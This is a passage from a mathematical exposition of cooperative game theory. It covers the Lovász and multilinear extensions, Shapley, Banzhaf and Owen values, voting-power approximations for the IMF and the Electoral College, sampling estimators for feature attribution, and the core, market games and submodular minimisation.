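The Lovász extension L also gives the Shapley value, through its average gradient over the unit cube. Where all coordinates differ, the gradient is the marginal vector for the order of those coordinates. The n! orders divide the cube into simplices of equal volume, so the average weights every marginal vector equally, as the Shapley value does. In the glove game, the slope of L in x₁ is 1 in four of the six simplices and 0 in the other two, so player 1's Shapley value is 2/3.

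The Banzhaf value is the gradient of F averaged over the cube. The derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is linear in each of the other coordinates. The average of a linear function over an interval is its value at the midpoint, so averaging over each coordinate in turn replaces it with 1/2. For player 1 in the glove game, the derivative x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃ averages 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The results differ because the two extensions form coalitions differently when all the coordinates are drawn at random. Under F, each player j joins independently with probability xⱼ, which is 1/2 on average. Under L, player i joins the players whose coordinates are higher than xᵢ. Given xᵢ, each of the others is in that coalition with probability 1 − xᵢ, so a low xᵢ makes a large coalition likely and a high xᵢ a small one. Averaging over xᵢ is then the same calculation as the diagonal formula with t = 1 − xᵢ.

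On the diagonal itself, where all coordinates are equal, L has no gradient unless the game is additive. Casajus and Kramm handle such kinks with a formula by Jean-François Mertens. It shifts every coordinate by a small random amount, which puts the coordinates in a random order, and averages the resulting slopes. For L, this again gives the Shapley value.

### Populations of different sizes

Suppose each player stands for a type of agent, such as a trade or a species, and sᵢ is the number of agents of type i. Casajus and Kramm describe the Lovász–Shapley value, which Casajus and Harald Wiese proposed for this case. It gives type i sᵢ times its average marginal contribution over the orders that rank the types from most to least numerous. If no two types are equally numerous, there is one such order, and the payoffs are the terms mᵢ · sᵢ whose sum is L(s). If every sᵢ is 1, all orders count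 and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

If 30 bakers and 50 millers can only produce in pairs, L is 30 and the bakers receive all of it, because the surplus millers undercut one another. With 50 of each, each group receives 25 in total. Adding one more miller would then reduce the millers' total from 25 to 0, so the value jumps where two groups are equal in size.

Casajus and Kramm offer two alternatives that use other extensions. The dual Lovász–Shapley value counts orders that run from the least to the most numerous type, and gives the millers 50 and the bakers nothing. The Shapley² value gives each type its size times its Shapley value, so the bakers receive 15 and the millers 25. The two rules distribute totals of 50 and 40, but only 30 pairs can form, so neither is suitable for dividing the output of fixed pairs.

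The Lovász–Shapley value has a similar difficulty when types are substitutes. If 100 people own a left glove, 40 own a right glove of one make and 30 own a right glove of another, the market can form 70 pairs. L equals only 40, the size of the larger right-glove group, and the value assigns all 40 to that group.

### Players who have already formed unions

Parties in a parliament often agree to act together before they bargain with anyone else. The Owen value accounts for such unions by restricting the order in which players arrive. The unions arrive in a random order, and the members of each union arrive consecutively, also in a random order. *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (Owen and Winter, 1992) shows how to calculate this value by modifying F.

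In *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, Giménez and Puente find the payments to the members of one union by first giving all members of any other union r the same variable yᵣ, since that union is either wholly present or wholly absent. They then replace every power of yᵣ with yᵣ, because a union can't be present twice. To get the Owen value for a member i of the chosen union, they differentiate with respect to xᵢ, set the coordinates of that union's other members to t and the other unions' variables to u, and average over t and u separately.

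Suppose the two right-glove owners form a cartel. For player 2, F becomes x₂y + x₃y − x₂x₃y, where y stands for player 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is y(1 − x₃), or u(1 − t), which averages 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. For player 1, F becomes x₁y + x₁y − x₁y², which reduces to x₁y when y² is replaced by y, and the derivative with respect to x₁ averages 1/2. The cartel therefore changes the payments from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

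Giménez and Puente replace the two integrals with a weight on each term. If a term contains a members of the chosen union and b other unions, each of those members receives 1/(a(b + 1)) times the term's coefficient, because t^(a − 1) integrates to 1/a and u^b to 1/(b + 1).

Their example is a seven-member body whose members have 50, 21, 20, 19, 13, 9 and 3 votes, with 68 needed to win. Without unions, the member with 50 votes has a Shapley value of 8/15, and the members with 21, 20 and 19 have 2/15 each. If the members with 21, 20 and 13 votes unite, they have 54 votes together. Any two of the union, the member with 50 and the member with 19 can then win, and the other two members cannot affect the outcome. Each of the three receives 1/3, so the member with 19 votes gains the most, even though it is outside the union. Within the union, the members with 21 and 20 votes receive 5/36 each, and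 the member with 13 receives 1/18.

### Approximating the vote total

In a weighted voting game, member i has wᵢ votes and a coalition wins if its members have at least q votes. Member i changes the result when the other members of the coalition have at least q − wᵢ votes but fewer than q. The derivative of F is the probability of this event.

If each of the others joins with probability t, their vote total has mean tW and variance t(1 − t)H, where W is the sum of their votes and H is the sum of the squares of those votes. When there are many members and none is too large, the total is roughly normal. Leech gives the resulting approximation, which comes from Owen:

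∂F/∂xᵢ(t, …, t) ≈ Φ((q − tW)/σ) − Φ((q − wᵢ − tW)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation, √(t(1 − t)H), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Integrating numerically over t approximates the Shapley value, and setting t = 1/2 approximates the Banzhaf value. The cost grows in proportion to the number of members instead of doubling with each one.

Suppose a company has one shareholder with 20 votes and 80 others with one vote each, and a motion needs 51 votes. In a random order, the number of small shareholders ahead of the large one is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 80. The large shareholder is decisive if that number is between 31 and 50, so its exact Shapley value is 20/81, or about 0.2469. The normal approximation gives 0.2470.

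For the Banzhaf value, the 80 small shareholders vote by independent coin tosses, so their total has mean 40 and standard deviation 4.47. The normal approximation gives the large shareholder a value of Φ(2.46) − Φ(−2.01) = 0.971, and the exact value is 0.974. The large shareholder is nearly always decisive because the small shareholders' votes mostly cancel out. According to Leech, almost all writers on corporate control consider a 20 per cent holder facing many small ones very powerful, and the Banzhaf value is closer to this view than the Shapley value is. If rumours or a common adviser sway the small shareholders together, their votes no longer cancel out, and the Shapley value's common t is the better model.

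The normal approximation gives a small shareholder a Banzhaf value of 0.036, about five times the correct 0.0073. A small shareholder is decisive only if the others cast exactly 50 votes. Their total is usually near 40 without the large shareholder and near 60 with it, so 50 is rare. A single normal curve peaks at 49.5 and therefore overstates the probability of 50.

### Treating the largest members exactly

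Leech's method avoids this error by separating the m largest members from the rest. It goes through all 2ᵐ ways in which the large members can vote, applies the normal approximation to the small members in each case, and averages the results. In the company, m = 1 is enough:

| Value in the company | Exact | One normal curve | Large shareholder treated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, large shareholder | 0.2469 | 0.2470 | 0.2470 |
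| Shapley, each small shareholder | 0.0094 | 0.0097 | 0.0094 |
| Banzhaf, large shareholder | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Banzhaf, each small shareholder | 0.0073 | 0.0363 | 0.0079 |

The single curve does much less damage to the Shapley value, because integrating over t smooths out the two peaks.

Leech found the same pattern in the International Monetary Fund, which had 178 members in his data. The United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes and Japan, the next largest, had 6.30 per cent. With a single normal curve, Japan's Shapley value was 1.9 per cent too high and its Banzhaf value 35 per cent too high. Treating only the United States exactly reduced these errors to 0.06 and 3.5 per cent. With the five largest members treated exactly, every error that Leech reports for the two values was below 0.4 per cent. He measured all these errors against a calculation with m = 15, which he took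 as accurate.

A second test used 100 members with very unequal random weights, the largest holding 29 per cent of the votes. The errors did not shrink steadily as m increased. For the sixth-largest member, the error in the Banzhaf value was 25 per cent with m = 0, 6 per cent with m = 1, 23 per cent with m = 4 and 0.5 per cent with m = 8. Increasing m until the results settle is therefore safer than stopping after one improvement.

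### Compound voting bodies and the Electoral College

The extension of a compound game is the top-level extension with the groups' extensions substituted into it. By the chain rule, a person's derivative is the derivative of the top-level extension with respect to their group, evaluated at the values of the groups' extensions, multiplied by the derivative of the group's extension with respect to that person.

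At the centre of the cube, the second factor is the person's Banzhaf value within the group. If every group's extension equals 1/2 there, as in a majority vote among an odd number of people, the first factor is the group's Banzhaf value. The person's overall Banzhaf value is then the product of the two. Owen derived a composition theorem for the Banzhaf value from the derivative at the centre and applied it to American presidential elections.

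The condition on the groups fails when two partners, a and b, must both agree to sell the left glove, because their group's extension is only 1/4 at the centre. Player 2's Banzhaf value is then 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8, half of what it was with a single owner. The Shapley value has no such product rule, because the groups' extensions change at different rates along the diagonal. Partner a's derivative along the diagonal is 2t² − t³, which integrates to 5/12, whereas multiplying 2/3 by an equal share of 1/2 would give 1/3. Together the partners receive 5/6, more than the single owner's 2/3, because each can block the sale.

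In a presidential election, the groups are the states, and the candidate who wins a state usually takes all its electoral votes. If n voters in a state each vote by tossing a coin, one voter's chance of deciding the state is about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 with a million voters. In a state with four times as many people, this chance is half as large, but the state has nearly four times as many electoral votes, so each voter has nearly twice the power.

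Owen (1975), in *Evaluation of a Presidential Election Game*, approximated the Shapley value of this game and estimated the likely error from the simpler game in which the states are the players. He found a strong bias in favour of the larger states and a small one in favour of the smallest. On 1970 census figures, a voter in California had 2.86 times as much power as a voter in North Dakota, although North Dakota had 2.87 times as many electoral votes per person. De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2020), in *"One Man, One Vote" Part 1*, reproduced his results for the 1960 and 1970 Electoral Colleges.

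These figures describe the voting rules and don't predict how often a real voter will matter. Suppose each of a million voters favours one candidate with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. The expected result is 20 standard deviations from a tie, and one voter's chance of deciding the state is practically zero. A voter's actual influence depends much more on how close the state's race is than on how large the state is.

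### Sampling along the diagonal

The normal approximation works for votes because a weighted sum determines the result. For other games, the computing time depends on how quickly one can evaluate F.

If F has a short formula, no sampling is necessary. The derivative on the diagonal is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and Gaussian quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, integrates it exactly from about n/2 well-chosen points. With 20 players, 10 points and 400 evaluations of F are enough to compute all the Shapley values. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use a related idea for machine-learning models. They approximate a model's behaviour near one input with a multilinear function that factors into small parts, then compute Shapley values from a small number of evaluations of that function.

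When F has no short formula, one can draw coalitions at several points of the diagonal and average the contributions. Ramin Okhrati and Aldo Lipani's method, Owen sampling, takes evenly spaced values of t, draws two coalitions at each, and weights all values of t equally. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that it is biased. In the three-player majority game, each player's derivative is 2t(1 − t), which is 0, 1/2 and 0 at t = 0, 1/2 and 1. These average to 1/6, but the Shapley value is 1/3. Using more values of t reduces the bias, but drawing more coalitions at the same values does not.

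Drawing t at random removes the bias. Pollmann and Staudacher show that this is equivalent to choosing the number of other players uniformly from 0 to n − 1 and then choosing a coalition of that size at random, which doesn't require F. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and drawing one t from each can reduce the random error. But a given t can still produce coalitions of many sizes, so some sizes come up too often by chance. Fixing the number of draws for each size avoids this.

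Pollmann and Staudacher compared these methods on a 100-player cost-sharing game, a 50-player voting game and three prediction models with 8 to 13 input features. Sampling by coalition size had the lowest mean squared error in all five tests. Owen sampling and the method that draws one t from each part were roughly tied for second, and unrestricted random draws were worst. The bias of Owen sampling therefore added less error than the extra randomness of the simplest unbiased method. Sampling by coalition size is harder to use with many players, because each player needs at least one draw for every size. In the 100-player game, this happened reliably only with 70,000 or more evaluations.

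### A leverage-based method for ranking features

Liu and colleagues designed a diagonal method for games in which computing each coalition's worth requires training a model. They aim to rank a model's input features by importance using as few training runs as possible.

The method uses 11 evenly spaced values of t, or 21 if there are at least 20 features, and combines the results with Simpson's rule, which weights the points unequally and is more accurate than a plain average. In the three-player majority game, Simpson's rule gives exactly 1/3 from the three points above. At t = 0 and t = 1 only one coalition is possible, so the method computes the derivative exactly. It then divides a budget of about five coalitions per feature among the other points in proportion to t(1 − t).

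At each point, ordinary sampling would mostly draw coalitions with close to t(n − 1) members, because there are so many of them. Liu and colleagues divide the probability of each size by the number of coalitions of that size, which shifts the draws towards small coalitions when t is below 1/2 and towards large ones when it is above. The divisor has the same form as a leverage score, which measures how strongly one observation can influence a regression. If a size receives any draws and has at most 100 coalitions, the method evaluates all of those coalitions. There are few very small or very large coalitions, and the calculations for different features share them, so a few training runs cover many contributions.

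Liu and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate of an average that differs from the Shapley value and belongs to a family called semivalues. The Shapley value gives each coalition size a weight of 1/n, while this average gives more weight to the smallest and largest sizes.

They tested it on data about concrete strength (15 features), personal income (11) and crime (121), with two types of model: LightGBM, which combines decision trees, and TabM, a neural network. The baselines included exact Shapley values, several variants of the popular SHAP method and simpler rules that need only a few coalitions. To score a ranking, they removed the features in order of importance, retrained the model each time and added up the losses in performance, with more weight on the first removals. A higher score is better. In the table, LeverageSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression,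 and ShapG uses only coalitions of related features:

| Data and model | Liu and colleagues | Exact Shapley | LeverageSHAP | ShapG (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, LightGBM | 0.532 (15 s) | 0.532 (12 min) | 0.508 (21 s) | 0.502 (7 s) |
| Concrete, TabM | 0.493 (4 min) | 0.491 (197 min) | 0.490 (6 min) | 0.499 (2 min) |
| Income, LightGBM | 0.073 (58 s) | 0.070 (3 min) | 0.070 (110 s) | 0.057 (15 s) |
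| Income, TabM | 0.054 (5 min) | 0.054 (19 min) | 0.054 (10 min) | 0.038 (83 s) |
| Crime, LightGBM | 0.201 (5 min) | Not feasible | 0.191 (2 min) | 0.203 (78 min) |
| Crime, TabM | 0.241 (28 min) | Not feasible | 0.199 (10 min) | 0.238 (14 h) |

These scores are good evidence that the method finds important features quickly, but weak evidence that it approximates the Shapley value, since exact Shapley values had the best score in only one of the four cases where Liu and colleagues could compute them. For the concrete data with LightGBM, the method and the exact values ranked the first seven features identically, then differed by two swaps of adjacent features. Liu and colleagues report numerical errors only for additive games, where they were at most about 10⁻¹⁴. In an additive game, a player adds the same amount to every coalition, so any weighted average of its contributions gives the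 Shapley value. Someone who needs the Shapley values themselves, not just a ranking, should use a method that gives all coalition sizes equal weight.

### Sampling orders of arrival

The gradients of L suggest another estimator, which averages the marginal vectors of randomly drawn orders. Pollmann and Staudacher describe this method, called ApproShapley, but do not test it.

Sampling random orders gives each player's estimate the same variance as drawing t at random, for the same number of draws, because the players ahead of player i in a random order have the same distribution as a coalition of the others drawn at a random t. Computing every player's contribution takes the worths of n nested coalitions for one order, but n + 1 worths for a coalition drawn on the diagonal: its own and one for each player who could join or leave. The estimates from orders also sum exactly to v(N), since every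 marginal vector does.

Sampling by coalition size can still be more accurate than sampling orders, because a player may by chance come early in too many of the sampled orders. One remedy is to include all rotations of each sampled order, formed by repeatedly moving the first player to the end, so that every player occupies every position once. Sampling orders does not work for the Banzhaf value, which requires each of the other players to join the coalition independently with probability 1/2.

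Sampling orders has a clear advantage in voting games. As the members arrive, the coalition changes from losing to winning exactly once, so each marginal vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Binary search along the order finds the decisive member. With 178 members, this means checking whether a coalition wins at most 8 times per order, compared with 179 times for a coalition drawn on the diagonal and its neighbours.

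## The core and market games: when the Lovász extension is concave

The Shapley value gives one division of v(N), but a coalition that could earn more on its own may reject it. The core contains every division that no coalition would reject. Because the Lovász extension L of a supermodular game is concave, it describes the whole core.

We can think of a core payoff p as a list of full-day rates. A player who stays for a share xᵢ of the day receives xᵢ · pᵢ, so the participation vector x costs Σ xᵢpᵢ in total. For any game, these four statements are equivalent:

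- The game is supermodular.
- L is concave.
- Every marginal vector is in the core.
- The core is nonempty, and L(x) is the smallest value of Σ xᵢpᵢ over all core payoffs p, for every x.

*The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalitional Games* (Adam and Kroupa, 2015) credits the result on marginal vectors to Shapley, with later steps by Robert Weber and Tatsuro Ichiishi. It credits the result on concavity to Lovász, who proved it for submodular functions. Decision theorists interpret the minimum in the last statement as caution because it is the expected value under the least favourable probability in the core.

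### Paying the longest-staying players least

To make Σ xᵢpᵢ small, we should pay little to the players with high coordinates. A greedy rule goes through the players from the highest coordinate to the lowest. We pay the first player what that player could earn alone, which is the least the core allows. We then pay the second just enough to bring the pair's total up to the pair's worth, and so on. The result is the marginal vector m for the order of x, and Σ mᵢxᵢ = L(x).

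No core payoff can cost less. Cutting x into layers, as in the formula for L, gives

Σ xᵢpᵢ = Σ (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · p(Sₖ) ≥ Σ (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · v(Sₖ) = L(x),

because p pays every coalition at least its worth. This inequality holds in every game.

Supermodularity ensures that m is itself in the core. Oyama proves this by following the members of any coalition S as they arrive. Each member joins the earlier members of S, and perhaps some outsiders, so it adds at least as much as it would if only those earlier members were present. Adding up these contributions gives m(S) ≥ v(S), and m(N) = v(N). So L(x) is the smallest total over the core.

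A minimum of linear functions is concave, so L is concave. Conversely, suppose that L is concave. Since it is also positively homogeneous, L(x) + L(z) ≤ L(x + z), a condition that Tanino also lists as equivalent to supermodularity. Let x and z be the corners for two coalitions S and T. In their sum, players in both coalitions have coordinate 2 and players in only one have coordinate 1. The sum therefore has two layers of thickness 1, reached by S ∪ T and S ∩ T, and the inequality becomes

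v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T).

The marginal vectors of a supermodular game are also exactly the corners of its core, meaning the core payoffs that are not averages of two others. The vector m satisfies p(Sₖ) = v(Sₖ) for every k. If m were the average of two core payoffs, both would satisfy these equations too. The equations determine every payment in turn, so both would equal m. Conversely, every corner is the only core payoff that minimises Σ xᵢpᵢ for some x. We can choose x to be non-negative, because adding the same amount to every coordinate raises this sum equally for all core payoffs. The greedy rule finds a marginal vector that minimises the same sum, so the corner is that vector.

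The core therefore consists of all weighted averages of the marginal vectors. The Shapley value is the average that weights all n! orders equally, so it lies in the core of every supermodular game.

### Three farms

Suppose three farms save money by sharing machinery. Farms 1 and 2 save 3 together, farms 1 and 3 save 2, farms 2 and 3 save 1, and all three save 5. A farm alone saves nothing. The game is supermodular. The last column gives the cost of each marginal vector at x = (0.6, 0.9, 0.3):

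| Order of arrival | Marginal vector | Σ xᵢpᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 3, 2) | 3.3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | (0, 3, 2) | 3.3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | (3, 0, 2) | 2.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | (4, 0, 1) | 2.7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 3.9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 3.3 |

The layers of x give L = 0.3 · 5 + 0.3 · 3 + 0.3 · 0 = 2.4, which matches the lowest cost in the table. Ranking the farms by their coordinates gives the order 2, 1, 3. Farm 2 takes part the most, but it receives nothing under this order.

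The six orders give only five different vectors, so the core is a pentagon. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 give the same vector because, once farm 1 is present, farm 2 adds 3 and farm 3 adds 2 whichever comes first. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* finds the corners of any supermodular game's core this way, by listing the game's marginal vectors and deleting the repeats.

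### What goes wrong with the gloves

In the glove game, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 produce the marginal vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither is in the core, because the first gives players 1 and 3 nothing, although they could earn 1 together, and the second does the same to players 1 and 2.

The only core payoff is (1, 0, 0), so the smallest core total at x is x₁. This equals L(x) = min(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)) only when x₁ ≤ max(x₂, x₃). At (1, 0.5, 0.5), for example, the core total is 1 and L is 0.5. The two also differ at the corner (1, 0, 0) of the cube, where the core total is 1 but L is 0 because player 1 alone is worth 0.

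L determines the core here, as it does in every game. A payoff vector p is in the core exactly when Σ xᵢpᵢ is at least L(x) throughout the cube, with equality at full participation. The layer argument shows that every core vector meets this condition, and checking the corners of the cube shows the converse. Adam and Kroupa use a stronger, local version, which requires the condition only near full participation. If the members of S stay all day and everyone else leaves slightly early, after a share 1 − ε of the day, then L = (1 − ε) · v(N) + ε · v(S). The values of L near full participation therefore depend on the worth of every coalition.

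Adam and Kroupa use L to define a larger set of payoffs, the intermediate set, which is never empty. It consists of the slopes of all linear functions that touch L from above at some point near full participation. For the glove game, it contains every payoff that splits the 1 between player 1 and one right-glove owner and gives the other owner nothing. The splits with player 2 come from points where x₁ = x₂ and both are larger than x₃. Near these points, L equals min(x₁, x₂) and bends downwards, so linear functions with many different slopes touch it from above. Where x₂ = x₃ and both are smaller than x₁, L bends upwards, and no linear function touches it from above. The intermediate set equals the core exactly when the game is supermodular.

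### Market games

The glove game is not supermodular, but it has a nonempty core because it comes from a market. In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) define a market as a set of traders who each own a bundle of divisible goods and have a continuous, concave utility function measured in money. The worth of a coalition is the highest total utility its members can reach by redistributing their goods among themselves. A market game is any game that arises from a market in this way. In the glove market, each trader's utility is the number of pairs they hold, min(left gloves, right gloves).

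Every market game has a nonempty core. To see why, suppose each coalition has a non-negative weight, and the weights of the coalitions containing any given trader sum to 1. Find the best way for each coalition to redistribute its goods, then give each trader the weighted average of the bundles they would receive in the coalitions they belong to. This uses exactly the goods that all the traders own. Because utility is concave, total utility is at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths, so that sum can't exceed v(N). By a theorem of Olga Bondareva and Shapley, a game has a nonempty core exactly when this holds for all such weights.

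The same argument applies to any smaller set of traders, so the game that remains when some traders leave also has a core. Shapley and Shubik also prove the converse: if a game and all its subgames have cores, some market generates it. Supermodular games meet this condition because their subgames are also supermodular.

### The direct market

To prove the converse, Shapley and Shubik build a market in which the players themselves are the goods. Each trader starts with one unit of a personal good, such as their own labour, and all traders have the same utility function:

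U(x) = max Σ y(S) · v(S), summed over all nonempty S,

where the maximum runs over all non-negative weights y(S) for which the weights of the coalitions containing player i sum to xᵢ, for every i. The weight y(S) is the share of themselves that the members of S devote to their joint activity. Shapley and Shubik call this the direct market of the game.

In the direct market, the weights on coalitions need not sum to 1, because several coalitions can be active at once. In the concave closure v⁺ they must sum to 1, because they are the probabilities that each coalition forms. Suppose any two of three players can earn 1, and all three together can also earn only 1. If each player gives half of their effort to each of two partnerships, the three partnerships run at half strength and earn 1.5 in total. So U is 1.5 at full participation, while v⁺ is 1. The partnerships couldn't earn this by taking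 turns within one day, because any two of them share a member, so their three half-day shifts couldn't overlap and would take a day and a half.

U(1, 1, 1) is larger than v(N) here because the core is empty. In general, U at full participation equals v(N) exactly when the core is nonempty. U equals v at every corner, and so extends v, exactly when the game is a market game. Aubin used the same function U for fuzzy coalitions.

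For the glove game, U(x) = min(x₁, x₂ + x₃). At (1, 0.5, 0.5), U is 1 and L is 0.5. If the coordinates are fractions of a day, the two right-glove owners can take turns under U, but their half-days overlap under L. U suits goods that can be divided and combined without loss, such as hours of work that people can schedule freely. It doesn't suit real gloves, since two half gloves don't make a wearable one. L suits players who all have to arrive at the same time.

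The gap can also come from a more complicated rota. Shapley and Shubik work out U for a game in which winning takes player 4 and at least two of players 1, 2 and 3:

U(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, x₄).

If player 4 owns a machine that needs two operators, and three operators each work two-thirds of the day, U is 1 because each pair can cover a different third of the day and keep the machine running throughout. L is only 2/3 because it corresponds to all three operators working the same hours.

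Core payoffs are the market-clearing prices of the direct market, as Shapley and Shubik (1975) prove in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*. If the prices are a core payoff p, a trader who buys the bundle x can't make a profit, since

U(x) = Σ y(S) · v(S) ≤ Σ y(S) · p(S) = Σ xᵢpᵢ

for the best weights y. Buying equal shares of everyone's labour breaks even, so the traders are willing to buy the whole supply between them. In the glove market, player 1's good costs 1 and the other two are free. Other markets can generate the same game with different prices. For any chosen core payoff, Shapley and Shubik construct one in which it is the only competitive outcome.

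### When L is the market's utility function

The layers of x are one permitted choice of weights in the direct market, so L(x) ≤ U(x) in every game. Algaba and colleagues prove that, for a market game, the two functions are equal exactly when the game is supermodular. If they are equal, L is concave, because U always is, and so the game is supermodular. If the game is supermodular, L is concave and positively homogeneous, so for any permitted weights

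Σ y(S) · v(S) ≤ L(x).

No choice of weights then gives more than the layers, so U = L. Taking turns doesn't help in the farm game, but it does in the glove game because the two right-glove owners are substitutes.

U can equal the smallest core total even when L does not. *Extendable Cooperative Games* (Azrieli and Lehrer, 2007) shows that U equals the smallest core total for every x exactly when the core is large. Suppose a list of payments gives every coalition at least its worth but may total more than v(N). The core is large if we can always reduce such a list to a core payoff without raising anyone's payment. The core of the three-player glove game is not large. The payments (0, 1, 1) satisfy every coalition, but reaching the only core payoff would require raising player 1's payment above 0.

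Suppose players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, and players 3 and 4 each own a right glove. The core runs from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1). The smallest core total is min(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄), which is also U, so this core is large. It also equals v at every corner of the cube. But at (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), U is 1 and L is 0.5, because the game is not supermodular. The smallest core total can therefore match v at every corner and still differ from L elsewhere in the cube.

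A large core also lets existing agreements survive when new players arrive. Azrieli and Lehrer give the example of a public enterprise that wants to add new products without raising the prices of the old ones or making one group of products subsidise another. In the three-player glove market, players 1 and 2 might agree to split their worth of 1 equally, but player 3's arrival leaves player 2 with nothing. In the four-player market, players 1 and 3 can keep an equal split if players 2 and 4 also split equally.

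### Why F does not describe the core in this way

The multilinear extension F also satisfies F(x) ≤ Σ xᵢpᵢ for every core payoff p, because F(x) is an expected worth and p gives every coalition at least its worth. The minimum of Σ xᵢpᵢ over the core is concave and positively homogeneous in x. F has both properties only when the game is additive, so it equals this minimum everywhere only in additive games. In the farm game at x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), Σ xᵢpᵢ is 2.5 for every core payoff and L is also 2.5, while F is 1.375.

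F also gives less information near full participation. Its slopes there are v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}), what each player adds when joining last. For the farms they are (4, 3, 2), which sum to 9, although only 5 is available. If farm 1 could save 1 on its own, the core would lose the corner (0, 3, 2), but these slopes would stay the same.

F is also unsuitable as a market's utility function because it is generally not homogeneous. In *Cooperative Investment Games or Population Games*, Azrieli and Lehrer (2005) study games that assign worths directly to fractional coalitions. They find that such a game may not be a market game even if all its subgames have nonempty cores, because a market game must also be homogeneous.

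Shapley and Shubik consider F better than U for studying the Shapley value. They note that F exists for every game, while U extends only market games. In the farm game, averaging F's slopes along the diagonal gives the Shapley value (13/6, 5/3, 7/6), which lies inside the pentagon.

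## Optimising over coalitions: minimise with one, maximise with the other

A payoff is in the core if no coalition objects to it, so one can test a proposed payoff by looking for the coalition with the strongest objection. A manager choosing a team instead looks for the coalition with the highest worth among those that fit the available places. Either search may involve up to 2ⁿ coalitions. In a supermodular game, one can use the Lovász extension L to find the strongest objection exactly. If adding members to a team brings diminishing returns but never lowers its worth, one can use the multilinear extension F to find a team worth at least about 63 per cent as much as the best one.

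### Finding the strongest objection

Suppose someone proposes the payoff vector p in a supermodular game. A coalition S objects if v(S) is more than p(S), and the difference measures the strength of the objection. The strongest objection comes from the coalition that minimises

g(S) = p(S) − v(S).

The function g(S) = p(S) − v(S) is submodular. Because p is additive, p(S ∪ T) + p(S ∩ T) = p(S) + p(T), and subtracting the supermodular inequality for v from this equation gives the submodular inequality for g. If p(N) = v(N), the payoff p is in the core exactly when the minimum of g is 0, its value at the empty coalition.

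The Lovász extension of g is Σ xᵢpᵢ − L(x). It is convex because L is concave, and evaluating it takes one sort and at most n worths. Its value at any x is a weighted average of the values of g at nested coalitions, and at least one of those values is no higher than the average. The extension therefore reaches its minimum over the cube at a corner. As Dughmi notes, if a minimising vector is not a corner, every coalition with positive weight in its average minimises g.

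F also averages over coalitions, so the multilinear extension of g reaches its minimum at a corner too. But it isn't convex, and a downhill search can stop before reaching that minimum. In the farm game, where v({1,2}) = 3, v({1,3}) = 2, v({2,3}) = 1 and v(N) = 5, take the proposal p = (1, 1, 3). Farms 1 and 2 together receive 2 but could earn 3, so they object with strength 1. With farm 3 absent, the multilinear extension of g is x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂. This rises at first when either or both coordinates increase from 0, so a downhill search that starts at the empty coalition never leaves it. The Lovász extension of g falls immediately along (t, t, 0), where it equals 2t − 3t = −t.

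### The subgradient step

For a vector x, let m be the marginal vector of v for the order of x's coordinates, with ties broken either way. The numbers pᵢ − mᵢ form a subgradient, the slope of a linear function that equals the Lovász extension of g at x and is nowhere above it. A step of size s replaces each xᵢ with xᵢ − s(pᵢ − mᵢ), then moves any coordinate outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. A player's coordinate therefore rises if the player's marginal contribution mᵢ exceeds the proposed payment pᵢ.

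These are the first steps of size 0.1 for the farms:

| Vector x | Order used | Σ xᵢpᵢ − L(x) | Subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | (1, −2, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) | 2, 1, 3 | 0.3 | (−2, 1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | 1, 2, 3 | −0.3 | (1, −2, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | (−2, 1, 1) |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 1, 2, 3 | −0.6 | (1, −2, 1) |

Some steps raise the value, so one keeps the best vector found and shrinks the steps over time. The nested nonempty coalitions at (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) are {1,2}, where g is −1, and {1,2,3}, where g is 0, so {1,2} is the better of the two.

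We can also use the subgradients to prove that no coalition has a stronger objection. Every marginal vector m of a supermodular game is in the core, so m(S) ≥ v(S), and a subgradient's total over S is at most g(S). The same is true of the average of the two subgradients in the table, (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Every coalition's total in this vector is at least −1, so g is also at least −1 for every coalition. By a theorem of Jack Edmonds, some average of subgradients always gives such a proof.

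### How quickly computers can minimise

Jegelka's *Between Discrete and Continuous Optimization* (2017) traces polynomial-time minimisation to a 1981 method by Martin Grötschel, Lovász and Alexander Schrijver. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A strongly polynomial algorithm meets a stricter standard, because its number of steps depends on the number of players but not on how large the worths are.

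Ene and Nguyen (2026) present the fastest strongly polynomial algorithm in *A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization*. It finds an exact minimiser with on the order of n² log n look-ups of worths and, apart from logarithmic factors, n³ further operations. Earlier strongly polynomial algorithms needed roughly n³ look-ups and n⁴ operations.

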